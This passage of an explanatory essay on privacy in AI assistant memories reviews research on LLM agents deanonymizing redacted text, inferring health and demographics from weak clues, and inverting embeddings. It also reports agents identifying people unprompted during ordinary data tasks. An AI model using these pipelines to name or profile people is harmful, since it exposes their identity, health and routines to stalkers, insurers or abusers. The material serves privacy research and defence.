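Software on Dana's laptop also can't count how many other people share her facts, because the laptop holds only her own memory. A provider could count them, but it would first have to collect many people's unblurred memories in one place, which would create a more attractive target than any single laptop. Even a very large crowd of people who share her facts wouldn't hide Dana from a thief or a headteacher who already knows whose memory it is.

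k-anonymity works better when a provider wants a few facts about many users. Suppose it counts how many people in each large region, by ten-year age band, used their assistant to ask about medicines. That table has three columns, and the provider can leave out any group below 1,000 users. Golle's results suggest why this is much safer than sharing entries, since year of birth and sex leave the typical person under 50 in a crowd of about 3,000 within a county. Sharing such counts would be one legitimate way to produce the "anonymized insights" that Meta's instructions for Muse mention, provided that nobody receives the underlying text.

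The counts can still reveal something about individuals. If every user in a group asked about epilepsy medicine, the total would expose all of them, however large the group. Repeated counts can also expose one person. Suppose the provider reports that 1,000 people in Dana's region have asked about carbamazepine, and a week later reports 1,001. Someone who knows that she was the only person to join that week can guess that she asked. Rounding both counts to the nearest hundred would hide this change with little loss of accuracy, but a rise from 1,049 to 1,050 would still move the rounded count from 1,000 to 1,100.

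## Can a language model name the person behind redacted text?

Unlike the Netflix ratings, an assistant's memory has no columns to match. To identify Dana from her redacted entries, someone would once have had to read them, pick out the revealing remarks and look those up by hand, and few people would do that for a stranger. A language model can now do it in minutes, for a few dollars at most. Its success depends heavily on what the person has made public, and much less on whether a filter has masked the names.

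### From loose remarks to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into four steps. A model first extracts details that could distinguish the writer. In Dana's entry, these would be the physics teaching, the only school in a small valley town, and a daughter who plays the harp.

In the second step, the attacker searches for candidates. If the attacker holds a collection of named profiles, software can compute an embedding for each one and keep those closest to the extracted details. On the open web, the model writes search queries instead. A model then compares the shortlisted candidates with the text and rules out those that don't fit, such as a physics teacher whose school is in a city. Finally, it rates its confidence in the best match, and the attacker discards low-confidence matches.

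The steps in these attacks are summarising a profile, running a search and ranking the results, all of which people routinely ask assistants to do. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that AI companies can reliably detect and block such attacks.

### Tests with a known answer

To score an attack, researchers need to know who the targets are. Lermen and colleagues arranged this in two ways. First, they found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A model stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the attack then had to find each person's account among about 89,000. Second, they split Reddit users' histories in two and had the attack match the halves.

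| Task | Targets found at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit posts in a large film forum to the same user's posts in smaller ones | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit posts before and after a one-year gap | about a third | close to 0% |

At 90% precision, the attack found up to 68% of targets. On the LinkedIn task, it found 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with all 89,000. The film task was much harder because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places.

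The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which adapts the Netflix attack and was built for tables. It works well on actual tables. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) hid each target among 1,000 Netflix subscribers and gave the attacker a few slightly altered ratings. With four ratings, the older method picked the right record about 91% of the time and GPT-5 about 95%. With only two, the older method was right 56% to 60% of the time and GPT-5 79%. So language models are somewhat better at matching tables, but the bigger change is that they can match ordinary prose.

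In the tests in the table, every target was somewhere among the candidates. Someone who finds a redacted memory can't count on that. Precision then depends on m, the share of targets who really are among the candidates:

precision = m × c / (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here c is the share of present targets that the attack matches correctly, w is the share it matches to the wrong person, and f is the share of absent targets it matches to anyone. Suppose c is 50% and both w and f are 5%. If every target is present, precision is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. If only one target in 100 is present, precision falls to 9%, so most of the names the attack produces are wrong.

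An attacker can compensate by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack would still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match, but I would not rely on that estimate.

That estimate holds only if the attack falsely matches no more than about one in a million absent people. The experiment included only 5,000 absent people, too few to measure a rate that low.

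The targets were also easier to identify than most people. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that the rate of wrong matches should still hold for other people, which is plausible but untested.

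In another experiment, an agent with web access received summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts whose owners the researchers knew. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per account. The summaries left out the owners' names and usernames but kept their employers, their schools and the names of people they knew. An entity detector would have masked much of that, so the result is weak evidence about how well redaction works.

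### Anthropic's published interviews

Text that a company redacted before publication is a better test. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned work they had published and gave them to an agent that could search the web. The agent matched six of the interviews to specific publications. A publication can have several authors, but some of these were theses, which have only one. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

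A seventh interview seemed to describe a paper that was still under review. Li did not count it, but expects that the paper's publication could expose its author, because new information on the web can make an unchanged transcript identifiable.

When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

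Two other teams tried to identify the scientists from their interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged that their agent had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues confirmed six cases, though they can't tell whether these are the same six that Li found. Neither team had a list of the participants, so both checked the matches by comparing details.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, ran their attack on all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced a confident answer for 124 of them, but 60 of these answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to a business. After rerunning the 60, they had a named person for 72 interviews. They repeated the attack up to four times on each of these and kept a name only if it came up at least three times, which left 42. They added one more with a second method, in which they never mentioned identification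 as the goal, bringing the total to 43 interviews, or 3.4%.

Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times, so a few of the 43 may be wrong. However, the main attack used only GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and a stronger one would probably have identified more people.

### Masking names in interviews with known subjects

To check guesses against known identities, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people. They chose people from a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and answer questions, and collected facts from the web pages these users had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview for each person about using AI at work, hinting at direct identifiers without stating them. Reviewers removed every person's name and any company name or book title that would identify the speaker. Human judges who saw a mixture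 of these interviews and Anthropic's real ones told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings. The best five correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The searches excluded results from Reddit, so the models could not look up the original post.

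Without web search, three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training, so cutting off the web doesn't remove the risk. With search, the main obstacle was finding any page about the right person. Once the name appeared in the results, the models answered correctly 91.2% of the time.

The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Six of the configurations listed many candidates, of which only 18% to 45% were correct. Among the candidates they marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could keep only the high-confidence candidates.

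Wen and Li then tested several ways of protecting the text, using a sample of 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved. The accuracy figures are averages over 12 configurations.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
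| Plausible false details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| A trained model deletes phrases that attackers are likely to use | 2.64% | 35.1% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews, and Kimi K3 alone reached that figure. Presidio changed so little partly because reviewers had already removed the names. The remaining text was mostly ordinary phrasing, such as a description of someone's job together with a project and the years it took. Such phrasing contains no names, numbers or addresses, so an entity detector is not designed to mask it.

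Real text gives a similar result. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they already knew to be identifiable. Agents still identified 26 to 40 of them after Presidio masked the text, but at most seven after a more elaborate method rewrote it.

The false details worked fairly well, but some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still named the right person.

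These percentages overstate the danger to an average person. Everyone in AgentDoxx had publicly introduced themselves online and linked to pages about their work. Nearly half were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors, who were the easiest to find, but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

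The 143 interviews were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named 95.1% of the people in them, but 48.1% of all 822 people, which is at most 78% of the 506 that any configuration solved. Presidio may do better on harder cases. The 3.4% for Anthropic's real interviews is probably a better guide to a mixed group of professionals than AgentDoxx's 48%, which is a better guide to people with a public career.

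### How small a crowd does redaction leave?

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the protection without trying to name anyone. They took records of real but unnamed people from US census survey data, chose five facts about each, such as birth date, state and occupation, and added an invented direct identifier such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 turned each record into a doctor's appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. It stated the details plainly, wrote them in odd forms such as slang or unusual formatting, or, except for direct identifiers, only implied them.

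Twelve tools then each processed the texts once, and another model tried to recover the details from what was left. If it recovered a direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified. Otherwise the team used the 2019 model by Rocher and colleagues to estimate the chance that someone who fits the recovered facts is the right person. If that chance was above one in five, the person also counted as re-identified. That threshold corresponds to k = 5, the minimum group size that several official guides recommend.

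| Tool | Stated plainly | Written oddly | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When the details were written plainly, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. Presidio and similar tools often missed direct identifiers too when the details were written in unusual ways. Azure had low figures, but it also deleted much harmless text.

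When the texts only implied personal details, the redaction tools made little difference. Many people were safe even without redaction because the attacking model often could not work out the facts. The average tool lowered the risk only from 32% to 28%, and with one tool, UniNER, the risk was 37%, higher than with no redaction. With 100 texts in each group, differences of a few points could be chance.

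Presidio worked much better in English than in Spanish or Chinese. On 50 of the profiles with plainly stated details, it left 48% identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Azure left 14% to 16% identifiable across the three languages, and GPT-4.1 left 24% to 26%.

RAT-Bench is more useful for comparing tools than for estimating anyone's risk. It includes only people whose five facts already made a correct match more than 90% likely, so the re-identification rate with no tool is 100%. To name someone the benchmark counts as re-identified, an attacker would also need a register to match against. However, the attacking model was GPT-4.1, because GPT-5 often refused to guess. Newer models that cooperated would probably recover more of the implied facts.

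### When nobody asks for a name

Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people when the user hasn't asked them to. They gave each agent two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. When the user openly asked for a match, without naming anyone, GPT-5 found it in 80% to 90% of cases.

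Each table had only ten rows and the question required both tables, so an agent could hardly avoid noticing the overlap. The rates would be lower in messier data. But an assistant with a memory always has a second source to compare against. Suppose Dana's assistant holds months of notes about her colleagues, and she asks it to summarise an anonymous staff survey. It might mention in passing that the complaint about the minibus sounds like the geography teacher.

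An instruction not to identify people cut the rate at which Claude identified them on the ordinary questions from 77% to 7%, and the agent still did most of its work properly. In AgentDoxx, a similar instruction lowered mean accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But among the cases where a model then declined to give a name, its searches had already found the name in 37%, and it still described the person in detail in 58%. Such an instruction can help an honest company that runs its own agent, though an attacker would leave it out.

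### From an interview to months of memory

The eight answers in each AgentDoxx interview totaled only about 800 words and included only about half of the facts the researchers had collected. A recorder like Computer History, which captures almost 700 words every ten minutes, could exceed that length within twenty minutes.

More text gives an attacker more details to combine. In the Reddit film test, Lermen and colleagues identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, both at 90% precision. In RAT-Bench, Presidio's failure rate rose to 60% on texts with nine indirect identifiers but no direct ones.

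Ko and colleagues tested a longer record, three months of AOL search logs. They removed the histories of people who had searched for their own names and picked 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. An agent with web access named ten of the 40 people, and public evidence supported each match. Because the team chose promising histories, the one-in-four rate doesn't generalize to all users. Still, the New York Times published the name of only one AOL user in 2006.

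The same team masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave all the conversations to an agent together. The agent identified one person by combining clues that would not have been enough individually. The place and employer suggested a group, the research topic and job narrowed it, and events mentioned in the chats matched a public career history. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. The other conversations led only to broad groups of candidates.

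A long memory also gives redaction more chances to fail. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied people who hide their account from an AI company by sending messages through an intermediary. They tested whether the company could match those messages to conversations it already held under the user's account. The company could match at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of roughly 30 coding agent users, while wrongly matching 10% of people it had no record of. For users of a general chatbot, the match rate was up to about 10%.

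A tool that replaced identifiers with numbered placeholders and smoothed out quirks of style barely changed these results. The attacker needed only one match, so the tool had to disguise every conversation. A longer history on the company's side did not by itself improve the matching, partly because it added candidates, and older conversations made worse matches.

Writing style can also identify a person, and no list of types covers it. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, each from a single text and without web access. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training, so a blogger or an academic is far more exposed than Dana. A summary in the assistant's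 own words probably hides most of her style, but captured emails and chat messages keep it.

Identifying the person behind an agent's memory can do more harm than identifying the person behind an interview. The scientists Anthropic interviewed risked embarrassment over how they used AI, while Dana's entries also touch on her health.

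## What can be inferred when the owner is already known?

A former partner who still knows Dana's password doesn't have to search valley towns or school staff pages to identify her, so he can look for things she never told him. In the redacted entry, the question about carbamazepine points to an illness, and the time she left suggests when she is out. The entry is from Wednesday, 14 October 2026. If her other Wednesday entries in term time also stop at about 15:40, he can expect the house to be empty then, unless somebody else lives there.

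A filter is unlikely to catch this routine, because no single entry contains it. Deleting "15:40" from the text wouldn't be enough, since a recorder's database usually stores each entry's time in a separate field.

### Adding up weak clues

Several vague clues can add up to a confident guess. Suppose half the people who take carbamazepine have epilepsy, 30% have nerve pain and 20% have bipolar disorder. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose also that three more of Dana's entries survive redaction. She looked up bus times to the school although she owns a car. She asked how to teach wave motion without a stroboscope, a flashing lamp that can trigger seizures in some people. She set a reminder for eight every morning and evening.

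| | Epilepsy | Nerve pain | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who take carbamazepine | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would look up bus times despite owning a car | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Would avoid a stroboscope | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Would set a twice-daily reminder | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| All four multiplied together | 0.9% | 0.024% | 0.016% |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of epilepsy as its product divided by the sum of all three:

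0.9 / (0.9 + 0.024 + 0.016) ≈ 96%

On its own, the bus search would raise the probability from 50% to 75%, the stroboscope to 83% and the reminder to 60%.

A filter that recognised health questions and deleted the one about carbamazepine would help a great deal. The former partner would then have to start from the whole population, of whom perhaps 1% have epilepsy. If everyone else behaves like the people with nerve pain in the table, the three remaining clues are 3, 5 and 1.5 times as likely for someone with epilepsy. Together they multiply the odds by 22.5, from 1:99 to 22.5:99, a probability of about 19%. But three more clues, each four times as likely with epilepsy, would bring it back up to 94%.

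The calculation assumes that the clues are independent and that Dana is the patient. If she gave up driving to save money, the bus search is not evidence about her health. If the tablets are for her daughter, that explains the reminder and the question about grapefruit just as well. Thelma Arnold's AOL searches would have misled a reader in the same way, because she looked up illnesses for worried friends. A confident guess can therefore be wrong and still do harm if someone acts on it.

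### Reddit users and invented people

Language models can make such guesses without anyone supplying the rates. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including age, location, income and relationship status. The researchers had first spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording every fact they could work out. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

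The researchers then ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that deleted the places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the facts the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% when users had stated the fact outright, but only from 78% to 64% when the researchers had needed to infer it.

The researchers were reasonably sure of only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight facts about each of 520 people), or about a quarter, and they scored the models on those alone. The 85.5% therefore shows that GPT-4 could find most of what a careful reader could find, but not that it could state any given fact about any given user.

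Staab and colleagues did not publish their Reddit data because of privacy concerns. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Reddit users with AI agents playing 300 invented people, which wrote 7,823 comments in simulated discussions. GPT-4 inferred 76% of the labelled facts about these people, and it still got about half of the locations right after the comments had been run through a Microsoft anonymiser. People who tried to tell the comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, hardly better than chance.

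GPT-4 also wrote the invented profiles, so some of the hints may have been easy for GPT-4 to interpret. But the models scored about ten points lower than on the real comments, so the test was probably not too easy overall. According to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), the invented users post less and write shorter comments than real ones. An assistant's memory would usually give a model much more information.

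### How much is only guessing?

If two thirds of a group are men, a program that always answers "man" is right two thirds of the time without reading anything. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the figures to compare a model's guesses with such a baseline, and it uses chat histories, which are closer to an assistant's memory than Reddit comments are. The data are the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also filled in a survey. Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed each user's gender, age band and country from the rest.

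The group sizes and the catch rate for each group give these accuracies:

| Fact | Commonest answer | Accuracy of always giving it | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man | 66% | 76% |
| Age (four bands) | 25–34 | 40% | 52% |
| Country | India | 43% | 81% |

The text therefore added 10 to 12 points for gender and age, and 38 for country. On age, an older statistical method did nearly as well as the language model, scoring 0.48 against 0.51 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and catch rate.

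Some of the success at inferring country came from language, since most Brazilians write in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, but in their method section they describe using the entity detector only to count what users had disclosed.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and gave their fluent English or technical skill as the reason. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age band. Such a model might classify Dana as a man because she prepares physics lessons, unless it also used cues such as "her daughter". Masking names does not prevent these errors,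 and an advertiser or insurer could act on them without Dana finding out.

For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories, and asked about more sensitive facts. From the ChatGPT histories, the model scored 0.71 on religion, 0.56 on income and 0.52 on voting preference, on the same combined scale. It scored higher on religion from YouTube searches (0.83) and on income from Google searches (0.62). A screen recorder could capture all of these sources in one place. The group was small, though, and 174 of the 212 were men. Always answering "man" would therefore score 0.74 on gender, which makes the model's 0.88 less impressive.

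### Interests and personality

A memory can also help someone predict what its owner will do next. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StreamProfileBench*, using more than 120,000 public posts by 7,451 users of five Chinese social platforms. They first masked ten kinds of personal data in the posts. Each model read a user's posts in batches and kept a running profile. After each batch, it was given a list of topic tags and had to pick out the quarter that the user would use in the next batch.

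Random choice found 23.7% of the right tags. Comparing the embeddings of tags and posts found 33.6%, and the best language model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.3%. Gemini 3 Flash found 70% of the interests that users kept up and 46% of the new ones. It was much worse at detecting lost interest, and wrongly chose 48% of the tags that users had dropped.

The test shows that masking personal data leaves much of a person's pattern of interests readable. It doesn't show that a model can predict an illness or a divorce, because the correct answers were topics that people chose to put on public posts. Private notes might reveal more, or might contain less about a person's interests and more about their work.

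Evidence on personality is weaker. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort users into three levels on each of five traits. Accuracy reached 61% at best, according to Euronews's *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, and did poorly on conscientiousness. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, which would be about 48% accuracy if the baseline were one in three.

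A model infers personality better when it can ask about it. Peters (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, compared a GPT-4 chatbot's judgements with users' scores on a personality test. When the chatbot acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, the average correlation was 0.117, which accounts for little more than 1% of the differences between people. When it steered the conversation towards personality, the correlation was 0.443, or about 20%. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three newer models on 555 interviews and urged caution about using them in psychology. Someone reading Dana's memory would learn more from facts about her life than from a model's view of her character.

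### Text hidden in embeddings

The embeddings that many memory systems store for search look unreadable, but an attacker can partly turn them back into text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding. The program embeds each guess, compares the result with the target embedding and uses the difference to correct the wording, until the guess stops getting closer.

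The method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages (roughly 25 words each) when it ran 50 rounds of correction and kept several candidates at each round. On web passages embedded with an OpenAI model, it exactly recovered 61% of those with about 32 tokens but only 8% of those with about 81, although it got most of the words in the longer ones right. In short extracts from hospital notes, where invented names had replaced the patients' real ones, it recovered 89% of the full names.

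In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to newer models. Using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and only five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters. All the prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, slightly longer than Dana's question about grapefruit. Repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier to recover. They did not measure how often the names of illnesses or medicines survived in partly recovered prompts. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which a company or a determined criminal could afford.

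An attacker may not need to know which model produced the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated embeddings from one model's format into another's without any texts embedded by both models, and extracted enough information to classify the documents and infer personal attributes.

In a real memory store, the danger depends on what else the attacker has. A thief with Dana's laptop would just read the text saved beside the embeddings. Inversion matters more if a provider stores only the embeddings on a remote server and treats them as anonymous, or if the software computes them before masking the names. Masking first would keep the name out of the embedding, but the carbamazepine question would still be in it.

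These experiments used short passages, whereas an assistant's summary can run to hundreds of words, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a whole summary exactly from one embedding. However, many systems split long texts into shorter pieces before embedding them. Adding a little random noise to each embedding also makes the text harder to reconstruct. At one setting, Morris and colleagues cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original level while search quality fell by 2%. They offer this as a defence against simple attacks, but a more determined attacker might train a model on noisy embeddings.

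### Voices, pictures and gaps

If a recorder keeps its audio, masking names in the transcript doesn't hide the voices. Dana's former partner could recognise a mutual friend from a few words, even if the transcript only showed [PERSON]. Software can also match voices, and banks have used it to check callers' identities. Automatic matching is harder when people talk over one another in a kitchen than when one customer speaks into a phone, so a bank's success rate is a poor guide to the risk here. A recorder can remove this risk by deleting the audio after transcribing it, as Apple's watch features do.

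Pictures are the strongest reason for concern, because a reader doesn't have to infer anything when a screenshot still shows what the filter masked in the text. Even a picture with all its sensitive text covered may show a friend's profile photo, the icon of a seizure diary app or a map centred on a clinic.

Placeholders can be informative too, because the label shows what kind of thing is missing and the surrounding text can supply the rest. A reader of "[PERSON] says the seizures have stopped since I started [MEDICINE]" still learns that the owner had seizures and started a medicine. If [PERSON_4] appears every Wednesday at 16:00 next to the word "harp", a reader can tell that this is the harp teacher.

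A more accurate filter can make each mask more revealing. Suppose 100 of Dana's 1,000 calendar appointments are sensitive, and the filter masks 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It then masks 90 sensitive appointments and 45 harmless ones. Someone who sees a masked appointment can be 67% sure that it was sensitive, compared with 10% for an appointment chosen at random. If the filter made no mistakes, a mask would prove that the appointment was sensitive. Masking every appointment would remove this signal, but Dana's assistant could then no longer remind her where to go.

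This argument about placeholders relies more on arithmetic than on experiments. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from simulated conversations. Simulated users with a disability declined to discuss the subject more often than those without one, and after a refusal the model's next guess moved towards disability. Although users choose to refuse and a program inserts placeholders, a reader can learn something from what is missing in both cases.

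## Does the risk grow as the memory grows?

By spring, Dana's assistant has several months of entries in its memory. Anyone who reads them has more clues to combine, and the filter has had more chances to miss a name or a password. The conversations change too, because the assistant brings up details it has stored about Dana and then stores her replies.

### What remembering does to a conversation

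Kaneko and colleagues measured this effect in simulations. They built 300 user profiles from US census survey records, each with 24 facts such as age, occupation, income, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each user through 80 conversations with an assistant, asking for help with everyday matters such as work, money and travel. Four models took turns as the assistant: two versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

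After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to the user's record. In one setting, the assistant could read all the earlier summaries while it talked. In the other, it started each conversation without them, although the summaries still accumulated. Users brought the same 80 requests in both settings, so any systematic difference between the final records came from the assistant's use of its memory. The same model then read the whole record and tried to infer all 24 facts. Leakage is the share it got right, with less weight given to facts that overlap, such as personal and household income.

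| Model acting as the assistant | Facts inferred when it read its memory | Facts inferred when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

Some of the 24 facts have only two possible values and are easy to guess, so the difference between the settings is more informative than the totals. Early in the run, memory sometimes lowered leakage, because users who didn't have to repeat themselves wrote less. Later it raised leakage for all four models, and the gap generally widened over the 80 conversations, which is less than three months of use at one conversation a day.

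The cause was a loop between the summaries and the conversations. In one simulated history, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later conversation, the assistant takes this for granted, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. More than a third of the replies from an assistant with memory brought back a personal fact from an earlier conversation in this way.

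In the first message of a conversation, users revealed exact facts about equally often whether or not the assistant had a memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with a memory and 12.1% without. Most of the increase came from facts that users had already hinted at, so the record became more precise.

To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued some runs for ten conversations and deleted everything the assistant said about a random group of facts. Users then stated 37 of every 1,000 of those facts exactly for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 facts left alone. If each deletion had affected only the user's next message, the difference would have been about 9 per 1,000 instead of 21. A mention therefore also makes later mentions more likely.

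### Correcting the assistant, or declining to answer

Users who correct a wrong assumption reveal the right answer; otherwise, the error stays on record. The assistants carried forward a wrong fact in only 3% of replies, and users corrected 31% of those errors. A third of the errors reappeared the next time the model inferred the user's facts. When users had instructions not to state their facts, they corrected only 3% of the errors, and about half reappeared.

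Declining to answer can also reveal information, as it did for the simulated users with a disability. In the runs with those instructions, users without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time when the assistant brought it up, while insured users declined 7% of the time. If 10% of users are uninsured, then 2.1% of all users are uninsured and decline, and 6.3% are insured and decline, so a refusal raises the chance that someone is uninsured from 10% to 25%.

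The model's guesses shifted in the same direction. After a refusal, it correctly identified 41% of uninsured users instead of 27%, but it also mislabeled more insured users, and its accuracy for them fell from 90% to 71%. Kaneko and colleagues found the same pattern for citizenship, unemployment and low income.

Claude Sonnet 5 determined when the simulated users declined to answer, and real people may be sensitive about different things. As with masked appointments, Dana could hide the signal only by refusing harmless questions as often as sensitive ones.

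### Perfect filters and a short instruction

Kaneko and colleagues also tested two filters that no real product could match. The direct filter rejected any message in which the user stated or confirmed one of the 24 facts, and made the user rewrite it. The strict filter, which could check messages against the user's true profile, also rejected those that merely narrowed a fact down. The researchers compared these filters with three more practical remedies. Two used a language model to make the facts harder to infer, one by rewriting each user message and the other by rewriting each summary before storage. The third instructed the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal facts unless the user raised them.

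These are the averages for Qwen and DeepSeek. Another model rated each reply out of five for helpfulness and, separately, for how well it followed on from earlier conversations.

| Setting | Facts inferred | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Assistant with memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory and direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory and strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
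| Memory, with user messages rewritten | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with summaries rewritten | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory and instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The direct filter is an idealised form of redaction, since it let almost no stated fact through, yet it lowered leakage by only five points. A filter like Screenpipe's would probably lower it less here, because its list doesn't include facts such as education, income or insurance. The strict filter lowered leakage more, but it removed nearly all the benefit users got from the memory. Rewriting the text also removed most of the gain in continuity.

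The instruction offered the best trade-off between privacy and quality. It cut the share of replies that mentioned a personal fact from 54% to 12%, brought leakage down to the level without memory and kept most of the gain in quality. A provider could add it today. But it removes only the extra leakage caused by the loop. Half the facts could still be inferred from the summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, inferred 56% and 60% of the facts from the two models' records made under the instruction, while the models themselves inferred 51% and 55% from their own records.

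The loop increases leakage more when the assistant reads more summaries. In a repeat of the experiment with a different model playing the users, leakage rose by 11 points with Qwen and 8 with DeepSeek when the assistant read every summary, and by 6 and 3 points when it read only the five most relevant to each message.

The evidence from real people comes from a pilot with eight participants. Each had 30 conversations with a DeepSeek assistant about matters in their own lives, and the researchers switched the memory on or off every five conversations. They asked participants not to state any of eight facts about themselves. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight facts for each person. It first inferred 31 of these facts while the memory was on and seven while it was off, and the count was higher with memory on for every participant. Seven participants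 had at least one correctly inferred fact that they did not remember stating. The pilot shows the direction of the effect but is too small to estimate its size.

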